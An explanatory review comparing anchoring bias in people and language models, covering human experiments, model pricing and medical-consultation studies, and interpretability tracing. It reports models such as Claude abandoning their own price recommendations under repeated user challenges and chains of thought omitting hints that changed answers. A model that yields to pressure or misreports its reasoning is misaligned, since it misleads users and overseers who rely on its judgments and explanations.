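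The students didn't seem to need to remember the number. Only 41 recalled it correctly, and the anchor's effect was not reliably different in the 105 who got it wrong. The effect also didn't depend on repeating an earlier offer. In a second study, with 628 people online, one group saw the random price but made no offers until a week later. Each extra dollar on the anchor raised their offers by about 13 cents, compared with 11 cents for people who had also made offers in the first session.

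Yoon and Fong suggest that the initial effect combines a temporary distortion with a lasting change in what people think an item is worth. The lasting change may depend on whether the anchor was high or low. In a third study, people who had seen high anchors offered about as much on average a week later as people who had seen no anchor, while the effect of lower anchors was more stable.

People come across many other numbers in an ordinary week, and *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested whether other numbers interfere with an anchor. For each of 13 objects, an on-screen slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and 512 people said whether the object's size, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, was more or less than that number of metres. They then estimated all 13 sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions about metres separated each anchor from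 its estimate.

Moving the anchor from 1 to 1,000 still raised the estimate by about 234 metres, an index of roughly 0.23. The anchor for the previous object had no reliable effect. The experiment shows that the number people compared with an object can still influence their estimate after they consider a dozen unrelated numbers on the same scale. Nobody gave an estimate immediately, so we can't tell how much the effect had faded.

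### When a second anchor follows the first

A second number about the same quantity, such as a counteroffer, might interfere more. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues studied this in *Variations on anchoring* (2019), using anchors that people produced themselves. For example, participants estimated the weight of a fox, an elephant, or both before estimating the weight of a donkey. The analysis covered 388 people and 21 scales, including weight, speed and temperature. The table uses the animals as an example, but its figures are averages over all the scales, in standard deviations from the estimates of people who had no anchor.

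| Earlier estimates | Shift in the final estimate |
|---|---|
| Low (fox) | −0.10 |
| High (elephant) | +0.15 |
| Low, then high | +0.12 |
| High, then low | +0.02 |

The second anchor clearly weakened the first. There was no reliable evidence that the first weakened the second, but the difference between the two orders was not significant either (p = 0.09), so the later anchor may not have more influence. These anchors also had small effects, probably because nobody had to compare them with the donkey. A second anchor might weaken the first less if people had considered the first as a possible answer.

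### How a cue can persist in a model

Ordinary use of a model does not change its weights, so nothing carries over from one call to the next except what the software puts in the context. A cue in one call therefore does not affect another call that doesn't contain it, even one made a moment later.

A chat with a model seems continuous because the software sends the earlier messages again with each new one. If a user returns after a week and the software sends the same transcript, the cue should have the same effect as before, unless the developer has changed the model. Deleting a number from the user's message might not remove its influence, because the transcript also contains the model's replies, and a reply that the number shaped can still affect the model.

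Some assistants also store notes about a user and add them to later prompts. If a note records that the user thinks a shirt should cost $78, that figure could influence a recommendation months later. The figure would stay the same until someone edited or deleted the note, or until the software stopped including it, whereas an anchor seems to fade gradually in people.

A cue's influence can also pass from one model to another. When several models work on a task, one may receive a summary of another's work. The summary could leave out the original number but keep a conclusion based on it. It could also keep the number but leave out that it was random, which would make an irrelevant anchor look informative.

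Training on a model's output is different because it changes the weights. If high anchors had raised the answers in many of the training examples, the trained model might give high answers even without an anchor in the prompt. A single anchored answer among millions would probably make very little difference.

These routes all work quite differently from how a person remembers a number. A transcript or a stored note is more like a slip of paper that a person is shown before every question. Training is closer to the lasting change in Yoon and Fong's students, most of whom no longer knew which number had caused it, but a developer has to do it, and it usually takes a great many examples.

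### Suggestions in the middle of a conversation

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* shows that a later cue can easily change a model's first answer. Without a suggested price, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, both small models that are no longer current, recommended median launch prices of $65 and $58 for a premium T-shirt. The researchers suggested a different price either before or after the model answered.

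When the suggestion came afterwards, the message began "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and then gave the price and who had suggested it, such as an intern or the consulting firm McKinsey. If the model didn't adopt that exact price, it received up to four more messages, each more assertive than the last. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the suggestion exactly. Where a row has two prices, the first is for Claude and the second for GPT.

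| Suggested price | Claude, suggestion first | Claude, one challenge | Claude, up to five | GPT, suggestion first | GPT, one challenge | GPT, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 0 | 13.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 / $26 | 2.9 | 83.5 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| $52 / $47 | 23.2 | 99.6 | 100 | 4.9 | 25.9 | 68.9 |
| $78 / $70 | 14.8 | 97.5 | 100 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 68.1 |
| $100 / $90 | 0.1 | 63.6 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
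| $160 | 0 | 12.6 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude abandoned its recommendation far more readily than GPT did, and it rarely chose a price in between. When the suggestion was $100 or $160, nearly all of its answers either matched the suggestion or stayed within $2 of its original price. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 as a competitive price. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 on the grounds that the shirt belonged in the luxury tier.

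The $10 price was probably harder to defend than the $160 price, though the researchers describe them as equally indefensible and find it notable that Claude resisted the low price much more. The product description gave a unit cost of $12, so a price of $10 would lose money on every shirt. It also listed luxury shirts at $100 to $180, so Claude could justify $160 by deciding that the shirt was a luxury one after all.

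The study concludes that both models move much further when the suggestion follows their own answer. This is clear for Claude but less so for GPT, which often settles close to a suggestion without matching it. When the $70 suggestion came first, 85.2% of GPT's answers were within $2 of it. When it came second, a rough calculation from the study's results puts the figure at only about 69%, even after up to five challenges. At that price, having already answered seems to have made GPT somewhat more resistant to the suggestion, much as seeing its first answer did for Gemma in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

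It is also unclear how much of Claude's reversal was due to the question "Are you sure?". The challenge expressed doubt, named a price and cited a source, all in the most recent message. Testing a challenge without a price, and a late suggestion without a challenge, would help separate these effects. The order of messages may matter too, since Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), cited in the pricing study, found that models give even more weight to an opposing view when it is the latest one in the conversation.

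Sequential anchoring in people is loosely similar, since a later number also weakens the influence of an earlier one. However, Bahník and colleagues' participants' estimates reflected both anchors, at least on average, whereas Claude usually replaced one price with another. The pricing study also can't show how long the new price would have lasted, because each conversation ended once Claude adopted it.

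### Records that carry a patient's opinion

Zuo, Wan and Wang, in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), tested a cue that continued throughout a conversation. One model played a patient in 1,273 cases from medical licensing exam questions, and another consulted with it for three rounds before choosing one of four answers. In the biased version, the patient favoured a plausible wrong answer and emphasised the symptoms that seemed to fit it. The researchers also gave the full record of each consultation to a reasoning model, o1-mini, which made its own choice.

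| Model that held the consultation | Its accuracy, neutral patient | Its accuracy, biased patient | o1-mini's accuracy from the record, neutral | o1-mini's accuracy from the record, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
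| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

All six models, which are all old, were less accurate with the biased patient, by 7 to 39 percentage points. The two strongest lost the least accuracy. Between 46.7% and 81.0% of the models' errors matched the patient's preferred answer. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one-third expected from random errors, but that baseline is probably too low, because they chose the most tempting wrong answer for the patient to prefer. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the patient misled the models.

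The results for o1-mini suggest that the patient's influence can carry over when a consultation is passed to another model. When o1-mini held the consultations itself, the biased patient lowered its accuracy only from 87.2% to 85.1%. When it judged from the other models' records, its accuracy fell by between 5.5 and 14.8 points. Those records included the other models' replies, some of which may have agreed with the patient, and weaker models may also have asked less useful questions.

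Zuo and colleagues report that bringing in o1-mini recovered most or all of the accuracy that five of the six models had lost. But o1-mini was also more accurate with neutral patients, so part of this gain came from its greater medical ability. With GPT-4o's records, the loss due to the biased patient grew from 8.5 to 12.4 points.

### Which durations are comparable?

Neither the pricing study nor the consultation study tests whether a cue fades as a conversation continues, because the user or patient keeps repeating the cue. Takenami and colleagues' negotiations are a little closer to such a test, since the seller's opening offer came several turns before the final price, but they don't isolate the effect of that offer.

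A better test would be to give a model Bahník's 13 comparisons, then varying amounts of unrelated text, then his 13 estimates. Researchers could then compare people and models by the number of intervening questions instead of by time. The model would still have the original anchor in its context, though, while a person would have to rely on memory.

It makes less sense to compare a person who returns after a week with a model in a new conversation. The model's anchoring index would be zero on average because the anchor is missing from its input. Starting a new conversation can be useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the model is less susceptible to anchors.

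An experimenter can also edit a model's transcript in ways that are impossible with a person's memory. Removing the anchor but keeping the model's first answer would roughly correspond to Yoon and Fong's students who had forgotten their number. A transcript with the anchor but no answer would correspond to the people who saw a random price and made no offer until the following week. If the transcript with only the answer had the larger effect on a new estimate, the model's own answer would contribute more than the anchor to the lasting influence.

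## What produces the effect in people and in models?

Psychologists have not settled on what causes anchoring in people, and each of their four main explanations explains some experiments well and others poorly. Researchers have traced how a number in the prompt affects a language model's answer, but mainly in small models, and the results don't closely match any of the four explanations. The two effects may well have different causes even where they look alike.

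### Four explanations of anchoring in people

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. In their account, a person starts at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away from it until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose someone believes the Mississippi is between 1,500 and 3,000 miles long. If they start from 200 miles, they will stop near 1,500, and if they start from 25,000, they will stop near 3,000. The bias comes from stopping at the near edge of the plausible range instead of continuing to the middle.

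Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), proposed selective accessibility instead. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, a person may imagine that it is about that long and picture the whole north–south extent of the United States. If the anchor is 200 miles, the person need only picture Louisiana. The knowledge this brings to mind is still fresh when the person estimates the length, so it influences the estimate too much. Strack and Mussweiler meant this to explain the effect of plausible anchors, and accepted that people might adjust from absurd ones to the edge of the plausible range.

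According to the scale distortion theory Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012, an anchor changes how large other numbers seem but not how the person imagines the object. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) gives the example of estimating a giraffe's weight. Without an anchor, 1,000 pounds might seem reasonable. After someone has considered a much smaller weight, 1,000 pounds feels heavier, so they choose a lower number for the same imagined giraffe.

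The resource-rational account is a version of adjustment in which stopping early is sensible. In the model that Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested, people repeatedly consider small changes to their current estimate. *Pause before action* explains that they are more likely to accept a change if the new value is more probable and the current value less so. The estimate can move in either direction, but on average it drifts from the anchor towards more probable values. It is best to stop when the expected improvement from another step no longer justifies the time and effort.

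In an invented example, the anchor is 400 units from the best estimate, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance on average. The first step moves the person 80 units closer, the fifth moves them 33, and the sixth would move them 26. If a step is worth the effort only when it gains at least 30 units, the person should stop after five steps, still 131 units from the best estimate. If a gain of 10 units is enough, they should take ten steps and finish 43 units away.

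The table shows what each explanation implies for the strength of anchoring when an experimenter changes the procedure.

| Change | Insufficient adjustment | Selective accessibility | Scale distortion | Resource-rational account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less time to estimate | Stronger | No clear change | No clear change | Stronger |
| Anchor already plausible | No effect | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect remains |
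| Comparison about height, estimate about width | Not specified | Weaker | Little change | Not specified |
| Other numbers in the same unit come in between | Little change if people remember the anchor | Little change | Much weaker | Little change if people remember the anchor |

### How the explanations have fared

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in total to test the prediction that time pressure strengthens anchoring. None found that it did. The combined correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086).

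Two of the studies are weak tests of the prediction that time pressure strengthens anchoring, because neither produced ordinary anchoring. In one, 290 people marked the distances between cities on a line, and higher anchors led to lower estimates. In the other, 60 people saw a grid of letters for two seconds and chose between two possible counts of the letter b. The anchor had no reliable effect on their choices.

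The river study found strong anchoring, but its time limit may not have hurried people's individual estimates. Half of the 180 participants had two minutes to estimate the lengths of 30 rivers. The limit cut the median total time from 266 seconds to 124, but most people under it reached only 12 to 17 of the rivers, so they spent roughly 7 to 10 seconds on each, compared with about 9 seconds for people without a limit.

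The best test asked 368 people three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. People with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average and those without one took 9.9, but the anchor's effect did not differ reliably between the two groups. However, the researchers excluded 52 people who missed the limit, and these may have been the slowest to adjust. They also presented each anchor as another participant's answer, so people may have treated it as advice.

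These results are good evidence against the idea that people adjust slowly in one direction. Röseler and colleagues still think some adjustment model is the most promising explanation, and suggest that people may move back and forth. The resource-rational model already allows back-and-forth movement, but it also implies that people with less time will stay closer to the anchor on average, so the results are a problem for it too. Lieder and colleagues did find less adjustment when time was more costly, and more when errors were. Röseler and colleagues reply that the procedure differed too much from ordinary anchoring experiments to show whether the effect was anchoring. The metastudy's support for the resource-rational model is mixed, since cognitive load strengthened anchoring but incentives made little difference.

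*Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019) provides a different kind of evidence for adjustment. Among more reflective people, those with higher intelligence scores were substantially less anchored, as would be expected if resisting an anchor takes both the ability and the inclination to think further. In the whole sample, though, intelligence and reflection explained very little of the variation in anchoring. The subgroup result would need to be replicated before it could count as strong evidence.

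Plausible anchors are a more basic problem for the insufficient-adjustment explanation, because someone who finds an anchor plausible has no reason to adjust away from it. Strack and Mussweiler cited a study in which Northcraft and Neale gave people prices between $65,900 and $83,900 for a house listed at $74,900. All the prices were believable, yet they influenced people's valuations.

Strack and Mussweiler's first experiment tested whether the meaning of an anchor matters as well as its size. They asked 32 students whether, for example, the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than a high anchor (150 metres) or a low one (25 metres). They then asked for either its height or its width. Estimates after high and low anchors were 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions were about the same dimension, but only 0.24 apart when the dimension changed. If the number alone produced the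 effect, it should have affected both dimensions, since both questions were in metres. But each condition had only about eight students, so the result needed support from other experiments.

Later attempts to detect the knowledge that an anchor is supposed to activate have failed. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) repeated a test from Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000), whose result they regarded as a signature of selective accessibility. They could not replicate the result in four experiments, and a fifth experiment with another method also found no evidence for the theory. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, Bahník asked people to name an example from the target's category after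 they had compared the target with the anchor. The anchor did not bring matching examples to mind.

These failures may be weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because Harris and colleagues also concluded that the reasoning behind some earlier tests of it was weak. A person could think about the Mississippi in a biased way without becoming quicker to think of other long rivers.

A distinctive result also supports the theory. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (2016), Bahník and Strack had people compare New York's average annual temperature with 102 °F. Compared with people who had made no comparison, they gave higher estimates of the average winter temperature but not of the average summer temperature. An anchor of −4 °F lowered estimates for summer but not for winter. The proposed reason is that a hot anchor brings hot days to mind, and people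 asked about summer would have thought of hot days anyway.

A simpler possible explanation is that an anchor shifts every estimate by the same proportion of that estimate's distance from the anchor. New York averages very roughly 35 °F in winter and 75 °F in summer, so an anchor of 102 °F would shift winter estimates more than summer ones. The effect on summer estimates would not be zero, but an experiment could easily have missed it.

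The best support for scale distortion comes from experiments that change the object being compared. Bahník describes earlier research in which an anchor influenced estimates of a camera's price about equally whether people had compared it with the price of the camera or of a GPS device. This is hard to explain if the anchor works by activating knowledge about cameras. But scale distortion does not easily explain his own experiment, in which anchors still had an effect after twelve other questions in metres. The later numbers should have distorted the scale again, yet the estimate immediately before had only a small, uncertain influence.

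People might have remembered each anchor, or used a separate mental scale for each object. Separate scales would be consistent with scale distortion theory, but the theory would then explain much less. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, also found anchoring when the anchor and the estimate were in different units, which the theory doesn't predict.

Anchoring in people therefore probably has several causes. Scale distortion may explain small effects of a number someone has just used, but effects that last for days must depend on something people remember, whether that is the anchor itself, knowledge about the target or an earlier judgment. None of the four explanations is well enough supported to be treated as the single human mechanism when comparing people with models.

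### How a number in the prompt changes the next token

A language model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer has attention components, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward components, which process the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

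Suppose the right answer to a question is 27 days and the anchor is 49. If the model's logit for 27 is 2 points higher than its logit for 49, then 27 is about 7.4 times as probable. If the anchor raises the logit for 49 by 1, the ratio falls to 2.7. The model will still usually answer 27, so an anchor can change the probabilities without changing the answer.

The logit for 49 might rise for several reasons. The model might copy the number from the prompt, whatever the question is about. The anchor might change which knowledge about the subject the model retrieves, which would be closer to selective accessibility. Or the model might have learned from ordinary text that a number written just before a question is often relevant to the answer. That expectation would be reasonable for text in general and would cause an error only when the number is irrelevant. The final probabilities could be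 the same in all three cases, so researchers have looked earlier in the computation.

### Tracing the anchor inside one model

Huang and colleagues used activation patching, which involves running the model three times. In the first run, they use the normal prompt and save all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens they want to study, which changes the model's answer probabilities. In the third, they repeat the second run but restore one saved activation, for one token in one layer. If this brings the probabilities most of the way back to those of the first run, the restored activation must carry information that matters to the answer. Repeating the third run for each token and layer maps where that information is.

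Huang and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, using six two-step questions and four stray-number questions that had all shown anchoring in their earlier tests. In the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer, but only through activations before the middle layers. Their effect was not clearly larger than that of the words naming the subject of the question. The model's own one-word reply to the comparison had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens early in processing.

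Tracing the effect to early layers shows roughly when information leaves the anchor's tokens, but the model might determine its answer much later. Information about the anchor starts at those tokens, and attention then copies it to later ones. After that, restoring the anchor's tokens makes little difference, even if later layers are still using the copied information.

The method also doesn't isolate the pull of the anchor, because adding noise to a number removes everything the number contributed, including information about the likely scale of the answer. Comparing a high anchor with a low one would better identify the activations that move the answer up or down. The study is best regarded as exploratory, since it used ten questions, all chosen because the model had been anchored on them.

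### Pathways instead of single components

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) used a more careful comparison. As in Owusu and Feldman's study, a sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and each of the 100 questions had nine candidate answers. This time the answers were lettered options, which included the right answer and both anchors. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length, so any difference had to come from the number, not the odd sentence around it.

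They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how far the average answer moved, as a percentage of the range of the nine answers. It also shows how much the anchor reduced the odds of the right answer relative to the anchor's value, calculated from the average changes in logits.

| Model | Shift after low anchor | Shift after high anchor | Odds divided by, low anchor | Odds divided by, high anchor |
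|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | −11.2% | +13.4% | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% | 40 | 1,200 |
| Llama, base | −3.5% | +4.2% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% | 2.2 | 4.1 |

The two measures show effects in the same direction but of different sizes. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, a high anchor divided the odds by about 1,200, but the average answer moved by only a fifth of the range. When a model is very confident, the gaps between its logits can be so large that even a huge change in the odds leaves the same answer most likely. The researchers traced the change in odds, so their results explain only the relative probability of two of the nine answers, not all of an anchor's effects.

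They estimated how much each component of the network, and each connection between components, contributed to the change. They then ran the control prompt, keeping the activations of the highest-ranked parts and replacing all others with those from the anchored prompt. If the odds stay close to their control value, the parts they kept account for most of the anchor's effect.

Tracing connections worked much better than tracing components. On a score that is higher when a smaller part of the network is enough to account for the effect, the best method for connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, and the corresponding method for components scored 0.60 to 0.71. The influence of an anchor therefore seems to depend on routes through the network rather than on a few "biased" components. However, connections are a finer unit, and earlier research on other tasks also found that they give better results,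 so the advantage may not be specific to anchoring.

These routes were concentrated in the earlier layers in Llama, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen, so early processing is not a general feature of anchoring in models. Post-training also changed some of the most important connections. The base and instruction-tuned versions shared about two-thirds of them, but a small set taken from one version sometimes accounted poorly for the effect in the other. For low anchors in base Qwen, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the effect when ranked using the base model, but 29% when ranked using the instruction-tuned version.

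High and low anchors shared between two-thirds and 71% of the most important connections within each model, and the connections found for one worked almost as well for the other. This may fit copying better than selective accessibility, under which high and low anchors should call up different facts, although the same connections could carry different facts. The multiple-choice design favours copying, because the anchor was always one of the nine answers. Connections that match an answer to a number seen earlier would help explain these results, but they might matter much less when a model has to produce its own estimate.

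### Attributing the answer to parts of the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo's *Anchors in the Machine* measured how much the anchor contributes to a model's answer without tracing the network's internal workings. He divided each prompt into four parts: an opening scene, the comparison question, the final question and the anchor. He then calculated the log probability of each whole-number answer from 0% to 100% under each of the 16 possible combinations of parts. The anchor's contribution, known as its Shapley value, is the average change in log probability when the anchor is added to combinations of the other parts.

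Anchors generally shifted the answers of all six small, older models in the predicted direction. The Shapley values were less consistent. In Gemma-2B, high anchors usually had higher Shapley values than low ones, and the expected answer rose by up to 36 percentage points when the anchors were 55 points apart. In GPT-Neo-125M, high anchors usually raised the expected answer by 4 to 10 points but had lower Shapley values than low ones.

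This conflict probably reflects the measure more than the model. The comparison averages the anchor's contribution over all 101 answers. An anchor that raised the probability of every percentage equally would therefore have a large Shapley value and no anchoring effect, while one that raised the probability of high answers and lowered that of low answers by the same amount would have a Shapley value of zero. The study is better evidence that anchors change the whole distribution of probabilities than that they change it in a particular way, and Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

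### Can people and models report the influence?

Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that people often deny that an anchor influenced them. These denials may be sincere, because someone who has seen only one anchor doesn't know what they would have answered without it. And the students Yoon and Fong tested were still affected by numbers that most of them could no longer recall.

People may also report an influence that experimenters can't detect. After Röseler and colleagues' letter-counting study, only 6 of the 60 participants said they hadn't followed the hints at all, and 16 said they had followed them a lot or very strongly. Yet the hints had no reliable effect on how often participants chose correctly. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but it is a reason to doubt people's reports, whether they say they were influenced or not.

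A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but the chain of thought is still generated text, not a record of the computation that selects each token. Researchers can test whether it reports what influenced the answer by adding a hint to a question and looking at cases where the hint changes the answer. Models often don't mention the hint in those cases, so a chain of thought that omits a cue is poor evidence that the cue had no effect.

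A mention of the cue is also ambiguous. Huang and colleagues had a model search DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for explicit mentions of the anchor, and found fewer of them on questions where R1 was not anchored. They suggest that other information in the reasoning dilutes the anchor's influence. R1 may also have discussed the anchor more when it knew little about the subject, in which case ignorance would explain both the mentions and the anchoring. A model can criticise a cue and still follow it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the analyst's "suspicious" statistics in Pradhan and Goley's experiment.

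An experimenter can check whether a model describes itself correctly by asking what it would have answered without the number, then removing the number and comparing the answers. With people, researchers can only compare groups, which doesn't show which individuals described themselves correctly.

### What a shared pattern says about the cause

All four explanations of human anchoring imply that estimates move towards the anchor, so this movement cannot show which explanation is right for people, or that people and models share a mechanism. Finding that the same factors, such as low confidence, change the size of the effect in both is only slightly better evidence of a shared mechanism, because this also fits almost any mechanism.

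A model that answers immediately is also a poor fit for the resource-rational account. It does roughly the same amount of computation for each token however serious an error would be, so it can't save computation by stopping early. A model that writes a chain of thought could adjust its estimate in steps, and some of those steps might appear in the text. Huang and colleagues see a partial analogy with selective accessibility, because the anchor and the comparison words affect the answer. But that theory is about knowledge of the target, and their tracing does not show what knowledge, if any, the anchor activated.

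The effect of response format shows how easy it is to find a misleading parallel between people and models. Anchoring disappeared when Röseler and colleagues gave people two answers to choose from. When Owusu and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Qwen two options, its answers moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 2% of questions, compared with 66% when there were nine options. With two options, high anchors lowered its average answer. But base Llama's answers moved as expected on 87% of questions with two options, about the same as with nine. Someone who had tested only Qwen might have concluded that people and models share a mechanism that depends on having many possible answers.

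Repeating the experiments that separate the human explanations, this time with models, would be more informative. A researcher could ask a model whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller than 150 metres and then ask for its width. If the anchor affected width estimates as much as height estimates, the number itself would probably be responsible. If it barely affected width estimates, as with Strack and Mussweiler's students, what the model knows about the Gate's height would be a better explanation. This would still be a similarity in behaviour, but a more specific one than a shared drift towards the anchor.

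Interventions inside a model can provide stronger evidence that two effects share a cause. Shapira and colleagues, for example, removed a few weights and reduced both sycophancy and useful updating. But both effects were in the same network, and no one can make the equivalent change in a person. A remedy may transfer even if the causes differ. For example, hiding an irrelevant number should work whether the judge would have copied it, adjusted from it or thought about it too much.

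## Does considering the opposite work on people, and does it work on models?

Considering the opposite usually weakens anchoring in people but doesn't remove it. In the two main experiments on realistic decisions, it closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor answers. A related method nearly eliminated the influence of a user's opinion in most of the language models tested, but it included so much else that considering the opposite may not explain the result. No published experiment seems to have asked a model for reasons against a numerical anchor and measured whether the anchor then had less effect.

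### Three versions of the method

The name "consider the opposite" comes from a 1984 paper by Lord, Lepper and Preston, which was about opinions rather than numbers. People who read studies of the death penalty tended to think better of a study if it supported their own view. Asking them to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but it helped to ask whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed the other way.

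In anchoring research, considering the opposite usually means giving reasons why the anchor may be wrong. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes an early example by Chapman and Johnson. People compared the chance that a Republican would win the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. Some then gave a reason why a Republican would win, some gave a reason why a Republican would not, and some gave none. Anchoring was significant among people who gave no reason or one that agreed with their anchor, but not among those whose reason went against it.

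Asking for a counterargument is different from supplying one. A car dealer who is told that the gearbox is worn has learned something about the car and should probably lower the valuation, whether or not there was an anchor. Asking the dealer for counterarguments adds no facts about the car, though it does suggest that somebody doubts the number.

Teaching people to look for counterarguments on their own would be more useful than either, because it could work when nobody else is there to point out the suspicious number. But it also has the least evidence. *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which considering the opposite worked online as part of a training process. Most of the evidence on anchoring, including that paper's own, comes from experiments in which someone asks people for counterarguments as they make the judgment.

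### Car experts and election forecasts

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer first tested the method on 60 German car experts (44 mechanics and 16 dealers) who didn't know they were in an experiment. The experimenter arrived in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000, then asked whether that was too high or too low.

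Half of the experts then gave their own valuations. The experimenter told the other half that a friend of his thought the low price was too low, or the high price too high, and asked them for arguments against the price before they gave their valuations. The table shows the average valuations in marks and an anchoring index calculated from them.

| Condition | Low anchor (2,800) | High anchor (5,000) | Gap | Anchoring index |
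|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Counterarguments | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

The counterarguments reduced the gap by two-thirds. The remaining difference of 347 marks was just short of statistically significant, but each group had only 15 experts, and the researchers reasonably conclude that some anchoring remained.

The friend makes the result harder to interpret, because only the experts in the counterargument groups heard about him and his opinion is itself a cue. An expert who hears that one person suggested 5,000 marks and another thought this too high might give a lower figure without thinking of any arguments.

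The researchers considered a related objection, that a mechanic might be too polite to tell a customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks, and that asking for arguments against the price removes this constraint. They replied that the method also weakened the low anchor, although politeness gives a mechanic no reason to avoid saying that a car is worth more than its owner thinks. They also found that experts who gave more arguments against the high price tended to give lower valuations (r = −0.39), but this correlation was only marginally significant, and there was no reliable one for the low price. The correlation could also run the other way, since an expert who already thinks a car is worth little will find more to say against a high price. Neither reply rules out the friend's influence, since he disagreed with the anchor in both groups.

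In the second study, 31 students estimated the probability that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and the probability that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate. They first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, a number they were told came from a random mechanism similar to a wheel of fortune. Some students then wrote three arguments that the event would happen, some wrote three arguments that it would not, and the rest wrote none. The table shows their estimates in standard deviations from the average for the question.

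| Arguments | After the 80% anchor | After the 20% anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| That the event would happen | +0.89 | +0.12 | 0.77 |
| That it would not happen | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

The arguments clearly moved the estimates but had no reliable effect on the gap between the anchors. Considering the opposite therefore seems to add a push away from the anchor rather than make people less sensitive to it. That push need not be as strong as the anchor's effect, and here it was stronger. Students who argued against an 80% anchor gave lower estimates (−0.26) than those who argued against a 20% anchor (+0.12), the reverse of ordinary anchoring.

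Each figure is based on only about ten estimates, so the reversal may be due to chance. It still shows how the method could overcorrect. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer acknowledge that people who wrongly believe they are biased can make an accurate judgment worse by using it.

### A larger test on public employees

Nagtegaal and colleagues tested a simpler version online with 1,221 people working in the UK public sector, about 31% of them managers. In one scenario, participants set the maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email. In the other, they rated an employee's performance from 0 to 100. Half of the participants first had to write two reasons why the anchor was too low or too high. The table shows the average answers.

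| Decision | Low anchor | Low anchor, two reasons | High anchor, two reasons | High anchor | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | 3.7 | 5.2 | 19.0 | 23.7 | 31% |
| Performance rating | 69.7 | 71.7 | 81.6 | 88.2 | 47% |

All four changes were statistically significant. The smallest was for low performance ratings (d = 0.23), and the largest was for high ones (d = 0.76). This is much stronger evidence that the method can help than the car study provides, although participants judged fictional cases and faced no consequences for getting them wrong.

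It is less clear how much the reasons themselves contributed. A person who has to explain why a limit is too low has also learned that the questioner thinks it is too low, and may raise the limit for that reason alone. To separate these effects, the experiment would have needed another group that read the same statement but didn't have to justify it. The answers became more alike, but the experiment also had no group without an anchor, so we can't tell whether they became more accurate.

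Stating the direction of the error is also hard in practice, because someone reviewing an employee may suspect that last year's rating has too much influence without knowing whether it was too high or too low. Asking for reasons in both directions would avoid this problem, but Nagtegaal and colleagues specified the direction because earlier research had found that more effective.

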